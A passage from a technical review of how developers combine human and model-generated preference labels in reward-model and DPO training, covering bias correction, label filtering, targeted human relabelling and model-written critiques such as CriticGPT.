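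The first part is ordinary DPO on the model labels. The second estimates how far those labels distort the loss. Apart from the weight u, this is prediction-powered inference with λ = 1.

When the person and the model agree on an anchor pair, the two losses cancel. When they disagree, ℓ(m) − ℓ(h) equals the current lead of the response that the person chose. Subtracting this difference lowers the loss by the same amount for each unit the language model adds to that lead, however large the lead already is. Under the ordinary log loss, each further unit lowers the loss by less. A flexible model could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by memorising a few disputed pairs.

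Pham and colleagues use the same correction and show that it amounts to ordinary training with altered labels. A label is normally 1 if the person chose response 1 and 0 otherwise. If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, and a person chose response 1 where the model chose response 2, the altered label is 4. If the choices are reversed, it is −3. Pham and colleagues think this amplification also pushes the model being trained in the right direction on similar pairs that nobody has labelled. The correction also amplifies raters' mistakes.

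Pham and colleagues also warn against using labels from a model trained on the anchor set. Such a model tends to reproduce the anchor labels, so its measured error and the resulting correction are close to zero, even if its labels are wrong elsewhere.

The weight u is used when the anchor set's responses come from a different source than the large set's. It measures how much more likely the large set's source is to produce the two responses in a pair. If that source is twice as likely to produce each response, the pair gets a weight of 4. With long responses, the weights can become extreme, and a few pairs can dominate the correction. For example, if one source gives each word of a 100-word response a probability 10% higher than the other does, the ratio for that response alone is almost 14,000. The weights adjust only for different responses to the same kinds of prompt, so they cannot make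 up for topics missing from the anchor set.

### What the error bound depends on

Xia and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained model's average score falls short of the best achievable. Up to a constant, it is

(1/βε) × [√(C/N) + √(Cν/n) + √ν × (error in u)].

C measures how flexible the language model is, and a more flexible model needs more data. The first term inside the brackets comes from random variation in the N model-labelled pairs and shrinks as the developer adds more. The second comes from the n anchor pairs, and ν is the rate at which human and model labels disagree. If the labels rarely disagree, there is little to correct, so a small anchor set is enough. The third term comes from errors in estimating the weights and is zero if both sets of responses come from the same known source.

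The factor in front shows that a weak penalty (a small β) magnifies all three errors. ε is a lower limit on the probability that the starting model gives to any response, and it is extremely small for long texts. The bound is therefore not useful for predicting actual errors, but it shows what they depend on.

Having ν below 1 in the second term doesn't guarantee a gain over human labels alone, whose usual error is proportional to √(C/n), because the bound leaves out constants. For a simple average with evenly split labels, the average gap between human and model labels has a variance of about ν/n, compared with 0.25/n for the average of the human labels alone. Even with unlimited model labels, the full correction therefore helps only if human and model labels disagree on fewer than 25% of pairs. This is the same condition as a correlation above 0.5, the threshold for λ = 1 in the previous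 section. Gemini's labels disagreed with 32% of Arena votes, so a developer would need a smaller λ on those data.

### DIPO and double robustness

Debiased DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. That assumption fails if, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xia and colleagues' companion method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimisation (DIPO), avoids scores and trains the language model to win as many comparisons as possible against its starting version.

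At each training step, the current model writes a response to a prompt, the starting model writes two, and the labelling model estimates how often the current model's response would beat the starting model's. Averaging over prompts gives an uncorrected win rate. DIPO takes the difference between the model and human labels on each anchor pair and weights it by how likely the current and starting models are to write those two responses. It subtracts the weighted average from the uncorrected win rate, and trains the current model to raise the result.

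DIPO builds on the method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). A doubly robust estimate depends on two models and approaches the true value if either is correct. Here, one model predicts people's preferences and the other describes where the responses came from, which determines the weights. If the preference predictions are correct, the differences between them and the human labels average to zero, so wrong weights add no bias. If the weights are correct, the weighted differences reproduce the preference model's bias, and subtracting them removes it. When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is proportional to the product of their errors, so errors of 10% and 20% contribute roughly 2%.

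Xu and colleagues checked this on film reviews, where they could calculate the true win rate of one model over another (68.1%). They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the model of where the responses came from with an unsuitable one, or both. Over 500 simulations, the estimates improved with more data as long as one of the two was correct. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. The experiment tests the property DIPO relies on, although it did not mix human and model labels.

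Xia and colleagues also prove that DIPO's estimate of the win rate is more accurate than one from human labels alone when both datasets are large, but the proof assumes that the labelling model's error shrinks to zero as the data grow. A systematic bias does not shrink with more data, so the guarantee does not apply when the labelling model has one, which is when correction is most needed.

In the film-review experiment, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 79.9% for the same method on pooled labels. On summaries, a simpler method without the correction did slightly better than DIPO (73.1% against 71.7%). A variant called DIPO+, which adds a second estimate from the human labels alone, did better than both, at 77.6%. Adding that estimate is equivalent to halving λ and doubling the whole objective. DIPO+ may therefore have done better because DIPO gave the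 model labels too much weight, or just because doubling the objective made the penalty relatively weaker.

### What the Debiased DPO experiments leave open

To test Debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They imitated a poor labelling model by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs to make an anchor set. A sentiment classifier compared the trained model's reviews with the starting model's. The win rate was 83.9% after training on the pooled labels, 93.3% with the correction and 96.1% with all labels correct. For summaries, the corresponding win rates were 65.0%, 78.8% and 80.4%.

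These are large improvements over pooling, but random flips are the kind of error that least needs an anchor set, because they weaken preferences without reversing them. After the restoration, 68% of the pooled labels were correct, so each preference kept about 36% of its strength. DPO trained on these labels would still favour the better responses, but by a smaller margin. The correction restores the full margin, and some of its advantage probably comes from that alone. A developer could get a similar effect by weakening the penalty β or, if the flip rate is known, by correcting for it mathematically.

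The "human" labels for the film reviews also came from a language model, GPT-4o mini. The labels for the summaries and for a third task, on dialogue, came from people.

A more serious gap is that Xia and colleagues' main results include no model trained only on the anchor set's correct labels. The calculation above suggests that such a model would be a strong competitor to the corrected one. At 40% disagreement, the correction has a variance of 0.4/n, compared with at most 0.25/n for the human labels. The same ratio applies to the first step of DPO training, when each pair's gradient is proportional to h − ½ with human labels and to h − m in the correction. The results also hint at this, since the corrected model slightly outperformed the one trained on all-correct labels when the models generated text with more randomness, on summaries (63.9% against 62.1%) and dialogue (68.7% against 68.5%).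 The all-correct model had five times as many correct labels, and if the extra ones brought no benefit, the anchor labels alone might have been enough.

Xia and colleagues also ran a dialogue experiment with a real labelling model, whose errors need not be random. A small Qwen model provided the model-generated labels and a larger one replaced the human labellers. The two agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The win rate was 72.3% with pooling, 79.1% with the correction and 83.7% when all the labels came from the larger model. This is better evidence that the correction can correct a model's errors, but the larger model also judged the final answers, and the comparison again lacks a version trained on the anchor labels alone.

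### A comparison with human labels alone

Pham and colleagues' image experiments do include this baseline. They used human labels for 1,250 pairs and model labels for another 3,750, and trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on two datasets. Of the two labelling models, Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 80% of pairs and CLIP on about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the PickScore for each version.

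| Generator and dataset | 1,250 human labels alone | Pooled with Qwen labels | Corrected, Qwen labels | Corrected, CLIP labels | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.90 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.57 | 22.84 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.60 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.44 | 22.53 |

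With Qwen's labels, the correction beat human labels alone in all four cases. The CLIP column serves as a control, since CLIP's labels match people's only half the time and should contain almost no information about their preferences. In three of the four cases, CLIP's labels did not improve on human labels alone. This suggests that Qwen's labels helped because of the information they contained, not because of a side effect of the method. In the remaining case, the first row, CLIP's labels helped almost as much as Qwen's, so that improvement must have another cause, perhaps the stronger push on disputed pairs.

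The gains were also small on HPDv2, and quadrupling the human labels there made little difference. When Pham and colleagues repeated their tests with 15 random seeds, scores typically varied by only about 0.01, but they might vary more if the generators were retrained with a different anchor set.

The researchers then replaced Qwen's labels with correct labels, 20% of which they had flipped at random to match Qwen's error rate. On the first generator and dataset in the table, training with the correction scored 21.72, and pooling the labels without it scored 21.49. The 1,250 human labels alone had scored 21.76, so discarding the model labels would have been slightly better than either.

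### Learning weights instead of subtracting

Driss and colleagues instead learn weights that reduce the influence of harmful labels. Subtraction keeps every model label and subtracts an estimate of the error these labels add to the loss. Weighting can't reverse a wrong label or guarantee that the result will match the raters on average, but it doesn't have to amplify a few disputed pairs.

Driss and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a linear model whose training labels are correct for half of all inputs and slightly wrong for the rest. Training on all the labels and then continuing on a small trusted set leaves some error, however many labels there are, but if the model is trained on the subset of labels that does best on the trusted set, the error approaches zero as the number of labels grows. The proof assumes a search over every subset of a given size, which is impossible in practice,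 so their method adjusts the weights step by step.

The same researchers tested how to divide scarce trusted comparisons between setting the weights and training. With 33,000 Arena votes as the base, they reserved 250 specialist comparisons for setting the weights and trained on the others. At every budget they tried, this gave a lower test loss than training on all the specialist comparisons. A few hundred trusted labels may therefore be more useful for deciding how much weight to give other labels than as extra training examples.

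### Correcting towards the raters

Like a corrected average, a model trained with any of these methods moves towards the choices of whoever labelled the anchor set, including their systematic errors, so the correction can make good model labels worse. In the first section's example, the intended share of choices for one response was 48%, but the raters' bias raised it to 51%. If a labelling model matches the intended 48%, the correction moves the result 3 points away from it. If the labelling model shares the raters' error, comparing their labels does not reveal it.

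Quality therefore matters more for anchor labels than for ordinary training labels. Because an anchor set can be small, a developer can give each comparison to a specialist, allow more time for it or have several people discuss it. With a fixed budget, this extra effort leaves fewer anchor labels and makes the correction noisier, but extra labels from biased raters would not remove the 3-point error.

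## Relabelling, filtering and choosing what people check

Bias correction adjusts what a set of labels implies on average without changing individual labels. Many developers prefer to work on the labels themselves by having a model judge each pair that a person has labelled. When the model's verdict differs from the person's label, they drop the pair, flip the label, or send the pair to another person.

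Suppose a rater and a labelling model are each right on 75% of pairs, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those. On the remaining 37.5%, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be the one. If they instead make exactly the same errors, they always agree, so there are no disputed pairs to filter or relabel, and 75% of the labels remain correct. The table adds a specialist who is right on 95% of disputed pairs.

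| Treatment of disputed pairs | Pairs left, independent errors | Correct labels, independent errors | Correct labels, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the human label | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Drop the pair | 62.5% | 90% | 75% |
| Flip the label | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Ask the specialist | 100% | 91.9% | 75% |

A developer who flips every human label that differs from the model's ends up with the model's labels. This helps only if the model is more accurate than the raters, in which case the developer could have used its labels from the start. If the developer drops the disputed pairs instead, every remaining label is still one the model would have given, and the human labels affect only which pairs remain. Only sending the disputed pairs to a specialist adds new information.

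Filtering also discards data. By the first section's formula, n labels with a random flip rate of e are worth about n(1 − 2e)² clean ones for settling a close question. A thousand human labels that are 75% correct are worth 250 clean labels, and the 625 that remain after filtering are worth 400. But if the model had labelled 1,000 new pairs instead of checking the old ones, the combined 2,000 labels would have been worth 500. Filtering makes more sense when the raters' errors are biased in one direction and the model's are not, because extra human labels would not remove that bias.

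### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate their labellers are. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each labeller's accuracy from several labellers' choices on the same items, without knowing the right answers. It starts by treating the majority choice on each item as correct and counting how often each labeller disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the labellers who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

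The method works because independent labellers agree more often the more accurate they are. For two-way choices, let d be twice a labeller's accuracy minus one, and let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate between labellers 1 and 2 minus one. If their errors are independent, c₁₂ = d₁d₂. Three labellers give three such equations, and solving them gives

d₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then d₁ is 0.8 and labeller 1 is right 90% of the time. Labeller 2 is right 80% of the time and labeller 3 is right 70% of the time. The method weights each vote by the labeller's log odds of being right, which are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so labellers 2 and 3 together narrowly outvote labeller 1.

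One human label and one model label per pair cannot show which labeller is more accurate, because their agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies. A developer might add a second model to find out. Suppose the person is right on 80% of pairs, and the two models are each right on 70% and make identical errors. Each model agrees with the person on 62% of pairs, and the models always agree with each other. The formula for estimating accuracy from agreement rates then gives 62% for the person and 100% for the models, so the developer would discard the person's labels even though they are more accurate.

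*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains that this worry is realistic because language models share pretraining data, model families and later training, so their errors need not be independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The method got 70.7% of 1,000 items right, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

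Simple rules can also supply labels. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) used rules such as preferring the longer response or the one with fewer offensive words, and weighted and combined them with a statistical model. On HH-RLHF, each rule matched 52% to 60% of the human labels on the pairs where it applied. The extra labels improved reward models trained on small human datasets but helped less as those datasets grew. The length rule matched 70% of the labels on MT-Bench, so labels built from it reproduce the raters' preference for long answers, even if the developers don't share it.

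### Reward models that vote on their own training data

*Secrets of RLHF, Part II* (2024) introduced a voting method that later work has often reused. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training data. For each pair, they averaged the models' score differences between the chosen response and the rejected one. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

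The researchers then sorted a held-out set by average lead into groups of 500 pairs and had GPT-4 relabel it. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest lead, 54.4% in the group with a lead closest to zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest lead. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest lead did worse than chance on held-out labels, but flipping the labels in that fifth made it useful for training.

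Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried a gentler correction in the published version of this work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024). They replaced each label with the sigmoid of the pair's average lead. The pair about studying has an average lead of −5.86, so its label falls from 1 to 0.003, almost a complete flip. Another pair, with two nearly identical questions about someone's running routine, has a lead of 0.0027, so its label becomes 0.50.

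Like the retraining that Das and colleagues studied, this voting pools evidence across pairs and adds only the information that the reward models learned in pretraining, but it can still improve the final assistant. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the assistant trained after 10% of the labels were flipped won 66% of GPT-4's comparisons with the ordinary assistant and lost 10%. On helpfulness, each won 20% and the rest were ties.

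On the original held-out labels, however, the reward models trained without flipping or softening labels did better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise. But fitting random errors in the training labels wouldn't help a model predict labels it has never seen. The uncorrected models must have learned something regular about how the raters choose, which could be a bias or a real preference. GPT-4's agreement with the ten models doesn't show which, since GPT-4 may rate the same answers low for the same reasons.

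Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for two ways of finding doubtful labels, one using GPT-4o and the other a majority vote of six public reward models.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
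|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip them | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Drop pairs that most of the six dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip them | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Dropping pairs by majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Flipping the labels on the same pairs lowered the score on three of the four datasets and halved it on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label doesn't help. A single judge choosing between two harmful replies will also confirm the human label about half the time, leaving many of these pairs in the dataset.

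The scoring may favour the majority vote. The six voting models came from the top of a public leaderboard, RewardBench, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of its top 20 models share a base model or very similar training data. The paper includes the reward model that did the scoring in this group. Data filtered to suit six such models could score well with a seventh even if people saw no improvement. Yeh and Li found that GPT-4o's comparisons of the final answers agreed well with people's, but they checked only 50 examples from one dataset. They also had no answer key, so they could not count how many good labels each filter removed.

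### Directing people to the doubtful pairs

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, uses a reward model to choose which pairs people should label. GPT-4o first labels every pair, following written instructions. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it to score both responses in each pair. They then rank the pairs by the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected.

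The leads, plotted in order, fall steeply at first, level off at the "elbow" and fall steeply again after the "knee". Before the elbow, the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's labels, and most of them are right. Errors become common after the knee. At the very end of the ranking, the reward model prefers the rejected response as strongly as it prefers the chosen one at the elbow, and the method flips those labels automatically. People label the pairs between the knee and the point where flipping begins.

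The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that rank well above the knee. The new model then ranks the pairs again, and people label another batch. Xu and colleagues ran this process on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the full dataset.

On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The method worked on only one quarter of the data, and all the human labels fell within that quarter, so people labelled roughly one in four of the pairs it used. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs raised accuracy by only about a sixteenth as much.

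In a version that started from the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels moved accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%, with a dip to 73.5% in between. Five rounds with human labels raised it to 87.7%. But when the researchers added human labels and neither repeated them nor removed doubtful model labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%. Scattered corrections apparently had little effect while so many similar pairs were still mislabelled.

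The researchers also trained a small language model on the final labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with the starting model's. On HH-RLHF, the trained model won 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for a model trained entirely on "human" labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels.

However, the "human" labels in these experiments came from the public datasets, with no new labelling by people, and were corrected automatically, according to an appendix. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label it disagreed with (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries), so that all the "human" labels matched the reward model's preferences.

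This makes the 6% figure hard to interpret. The labels came from a reward model trained on about 161,000 human comparisons, so they reflect much more human judgement than their number suggests. The 89.6% also measures how well one reward model reproduces another's labels, which should be easier than predicting people's choices because a fixed reward model makes no random errors. By the same standard, the original raters were right on only 75% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, about as accurate as GPT-4o's initial labels.

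The correction matters most for the pairs that the method selects. Xu and colleagues made the correction because raters' mistakes tend to fall among these same hard pairs, and the method would have spread them. A developer who hires people to label those pairs will face the same problem. The experiment shows what targeted labels can do when their source is consistent on hard pairs. A well-briefed specialist might be that consistent, but a hurried rater probably is not.

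The win rates have a similar complication. The all-human model won just 51.0% of comparisons when trained on the original, unflipped labels. Relabelling by a reward model added 4.7 points without any new human labels, and the targeted method scored another 2.4 points higher. That 2.4-point gap is about twice its standard error on 4,000 test prompts, before allowing for variation between training runs. It is unlikely to come from GPT-4o and Claude favouring similar responses, since the model trained on GPT-4o's labels alone did no better than the starting model. The main results also don't include a reward model trained on the 6% alone, though those roughly 9,700 labels are so consistent that they might have trained a good one without GPT-4o.

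The ranking also leaves out how well people would do on each pair. If a person is right with probability h and the model with probability m, replacing the model's label with the person's changes the chance of a correct label by h − m. On a matter of taste where the model is right half the time and a rater 55% of the time, a check gains 5 percentage points. On a question about the developers' own policy, the model might be right 60% of the time and a briefed rater 95%, so a check gains 35 points, even though the model looks more reliable there than on the matter of taste. A reward model trained on the model's labels can show where those labels are inconsistent, but not which pairs people would label more accurately.

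### Skywork-Reward-V2

People labelled pairs from scratch for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which started with 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Groups of language models labelled many more pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team then trained a reward model on the language models' labels and used its mistakes on the human-labelled pairs to choose which kinds of pair to label next. This first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs.

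The second stage used no people. It kept an existing label only if the label matched the output of a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified, and also matched the output of either the language models or the main reward model from the first stage.

The researchers tested parts of the first stage by measuring a reward model's average score on standard benchmarks. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points over one round, which could easily be chance. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. Over eight rounds, filtering without human guidance raised the score from 71.0 to 74.2, while with human guidance the score reached 79.0.

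A separate test compared three ways for people to check the labels, all starting from a score of 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Model-written guidance for each pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search, code execution and advanced language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each method used a different sample of pairs, and differences between samples alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain is therefore not clear evidence that an unaided second look improved the data, but the 3.2-point gain is well outside that range. Search results and the output of code that reads outside files can add new information. They would help with much of the dataset, since about 40% of the pairs involve requests for information and a third involve coding.

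A language model with the same tools might therefore have produced much of the gain without any people. The researchers did not test this, although they added models with web search late in the project. Their experience partly supports the idea, since they found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and coding, and some questions were too specialised for the annotators to judge without help.

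Other results suggest that people contributed more than operating the tools. Language models alone matched the trusted labels less often than people without tools did. The models matched 75% of the labels on uncontroversial pairs, 6 points below people, and 63% on potentially controversial pairs, 13 points below people, where a search is less likely to settle the question. The trusted labels came from the same annotation project, so familiarity with its conventions probably helped people in this comparison. But developers want labels to convey those conventions, among other things, and a model can't reliably follow conventions it has never seen.

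The second stage provides a direct check on filtering by agreement. Annotators examined samples of the labels that different filters would keep or flip.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flips |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
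| Gold model and main model | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier models worked no better than using the Gemma model alone, as expected if the two make many of the same errors. The gold model did much better because it had learned from the newly verified labels. This difference may also explain why flipping helped here but mostly hurt in Yeh and Li's tests. If the remaining errors are random, a flipped label that is right 60% of the time is worth only 4% of a clean one, rising to 71% if it is right 92% of the time. In the eight-round test, flipping the rejected pairs and adding them back raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0 with human guidance, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 without it.

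### What filtering removes

Dropping human labels that a model disagrees with can remove minority preferences as well as mistakes. Suppose 75% of people prefer short answers to some type of question, 25% prefer long ones, and the model picks the short answer 80% of the time, regardless of who is asking. The labels that remain are the 60% of the original set where both chose the short answer and the 5% where both chose the long one. The majority's share rises from 75% to 92%, and the Bradley–Terry score difference rises from 1.10 to 2.48. Flipping the disputed labels instead would distort the split less in this case, because the majority's share would rise only to 80%. If the model always picked the short answer, either method would remove every label favouring long ones.

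*Skywork-Reward-V2* narrowed the range of preferences before any filter ran. For each pair, language models described what a good answer should contain, and annotators judged the pair by that description rather than their own taste. People edited the descriptions for the pairs they verified. The team prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded a pair if the annotator could not decide which response was better. The paper acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences, and that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless.

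Filters also remove labels from people who have information the labelling model lacks. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous drug interaction after the model's training ends. A pharmacist prefers the answer that warns about it, but the model picks the smoother answer that doesn't. An agreement filter drops the pharmacist's label along with other raters' careless mistakes, even though that label is one of the few that could have given the reward model information missing from the labelling model.

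Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal either loss. The Skywork researchers noticed that the pairs in several test sets have a clearly better response. A reward model trained only on clear-cut pairs will do well on such tests. To learn what a filter removes, a developer has to look at the discarded pairs. People could relabel a random sample of 200 to estimate the share of discarded pairs with good labels, with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Asking the original raters again, where possible, would help distinguish settled preferences from slips.

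People also need to check a random sample of the pairs that pass the filter. In Kohli's test, about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong, and a developer who sends people only the disputed pairs would never see those errors.

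## Model-written critiques for raters and reward models

A person who checks a label adds information only if they can see what is wrong with the answers. When answers are long or technical, raters often can't do this in the time they have. Critiques written by a language model can help them, and can also help a reward model score responses.

### Finding a fault and checking one

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens only files in the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer works out the file's full path and checks that it starts with "/safedir". The function passes a quick test, since it opens /safedir/notes.txt and refuses /home/notes.txt. But it also opens /safedir_private/keys.txt, which is in a different directory, because that path starts with "/safedir" too.

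The model's critique pointed out that someone could get around the code's check by giving a directory a similar name. A rater could read the code several times without thinking of this, but one who reads the critique can confirm the fault in a minute, because checking a stated fault means considering one possibility rather than everything that might be wrong. The critique adds usable information but nothing new in the strict sense, since the fault was already in the code and knowledge of such tricks was already in the model.

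The critique also contained weaker complaints. One was that the function could only read files, although the user had not asked for it to write them. Raters therefore have to judge the critique as well as the response.

A simple model shows how this affects a comparison. Suppose one response has a serious fault and the other has none. The rater notices the real fault with probability d and accepts a false complaint about the sound response with probability f. If the rater sees a fault in only one response, they choose the other, and otherwise they guess. The probability of choosing the sound response is then

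½ + (d − f)/2.

If a critique raises d from 0.3 to 0.6 and f stays at zero, accuracy rises from 65% to 80%. If f also rises to 0.2, accuracy reaches only 70%. A critique that raises both equally doesn't improve accuracy.

Some complaints are easy to confirm but don't settle which response is better. For example, a critique might be that a medical answer doesn't tell the user to see a doctor. The rater can confirm the omission, but it is a fault only if the developers want that advice in every medical answer. The critic can't determine from the response whether they do, and a more detailed critique wouldn't help.

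People can also agree about a critique without agreeing about the underlying question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains specialists' ratings of 951 critiques on subjects such as ethics and decision theory, where there is no accepted way to establish the answer. Four specialists gave one objection to approval voting (in which people can vote for several candidates) overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1. Their agreement about the objection doesn't show whether approval voting is a good system.

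### Early experiments with summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Labellers listed the faults in summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had deliberately hidden. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

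The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share was similar with help (71%) and without (73%). But assisted labellers listed more criticisms, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. In the formula, f may have risen along with d.

Reward models usually need comparisons, and Saunders and colleagues had tried those first. They measured how often one labeller matched the combined choice of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques improved this agreement significantly, but model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. They dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling to detect an effect. The test may also have been too strict, because a labeller who used a critique to find a fault that all five had missed would have counted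 as wrong.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. The known bugs made the rankings more consistent, because contractors could check whether a critique mentioned them.

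Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and over 80% on inserted ones. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. However, people had already caught all of the natural bugs, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how well the critic would do on natural bugs that people miss, where its help would be most valuable.

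CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. These human-model teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided people about as often.

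Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. They did not know which balance would help raters most. By the formula above, an extra comment helps a comparison only if it raises d by more than f.

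Better critiques don't necessarily produce better preference labels. McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing this on ordinary data when they ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Contractors reviewed the answers it flagged, along with its critiques, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped raters, because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that didn't exist.

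In a more direct test, contractors had 20 minutes to identify which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed all its tests, and they could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, and a critic that wrote only one critique per solution could not spot the bugs in these.

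Neither study trained a reward model on preference labels from assisted raters. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but noted that critics could also introduce consistent new errors into the labels, which might make training worse. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, so the detection rates are out of date, but the concern about new errors applies however many bugs a critic finds.

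### Critiques for the reward model itself

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) adds a critique from another language model to the reward model's input. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) trains the reward model to write its own critique before giving a score. Either critique can turn a subtle difference into an explicit statement, such as "the second step divides by the wrong number". Without the critique, a reward model trained on few human labels might learn from the same comparison to prefer longer answers.

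On RewardBench, writing critiques first raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. The work on synthetic critiques found that good critiques let reward models learn more from the same number of human comparisons, while poor critiques made them less accurate. Good critiques can therefore reduce the need for human labels, but part of the gain may be knowledge passed on from a stronger model, as with GPT-4's labels in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues. For instance, the training critiques for Critique-out-Loud came from a much larger model.

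Scoring a response only by its critiques can lose information. Saunders and colleagues had their model choose between an honest summary and a misleading one, either by estimating directly whether each had a flaw or by writing several critiques of each and using the highest helpfulness score. Writing more critiques improved the second method, but it never matched the first. The model apparently detected signs of a bad summary that it did not put into words. Its helpfulness scores may also have favoured trivial criticisms over serious ones.

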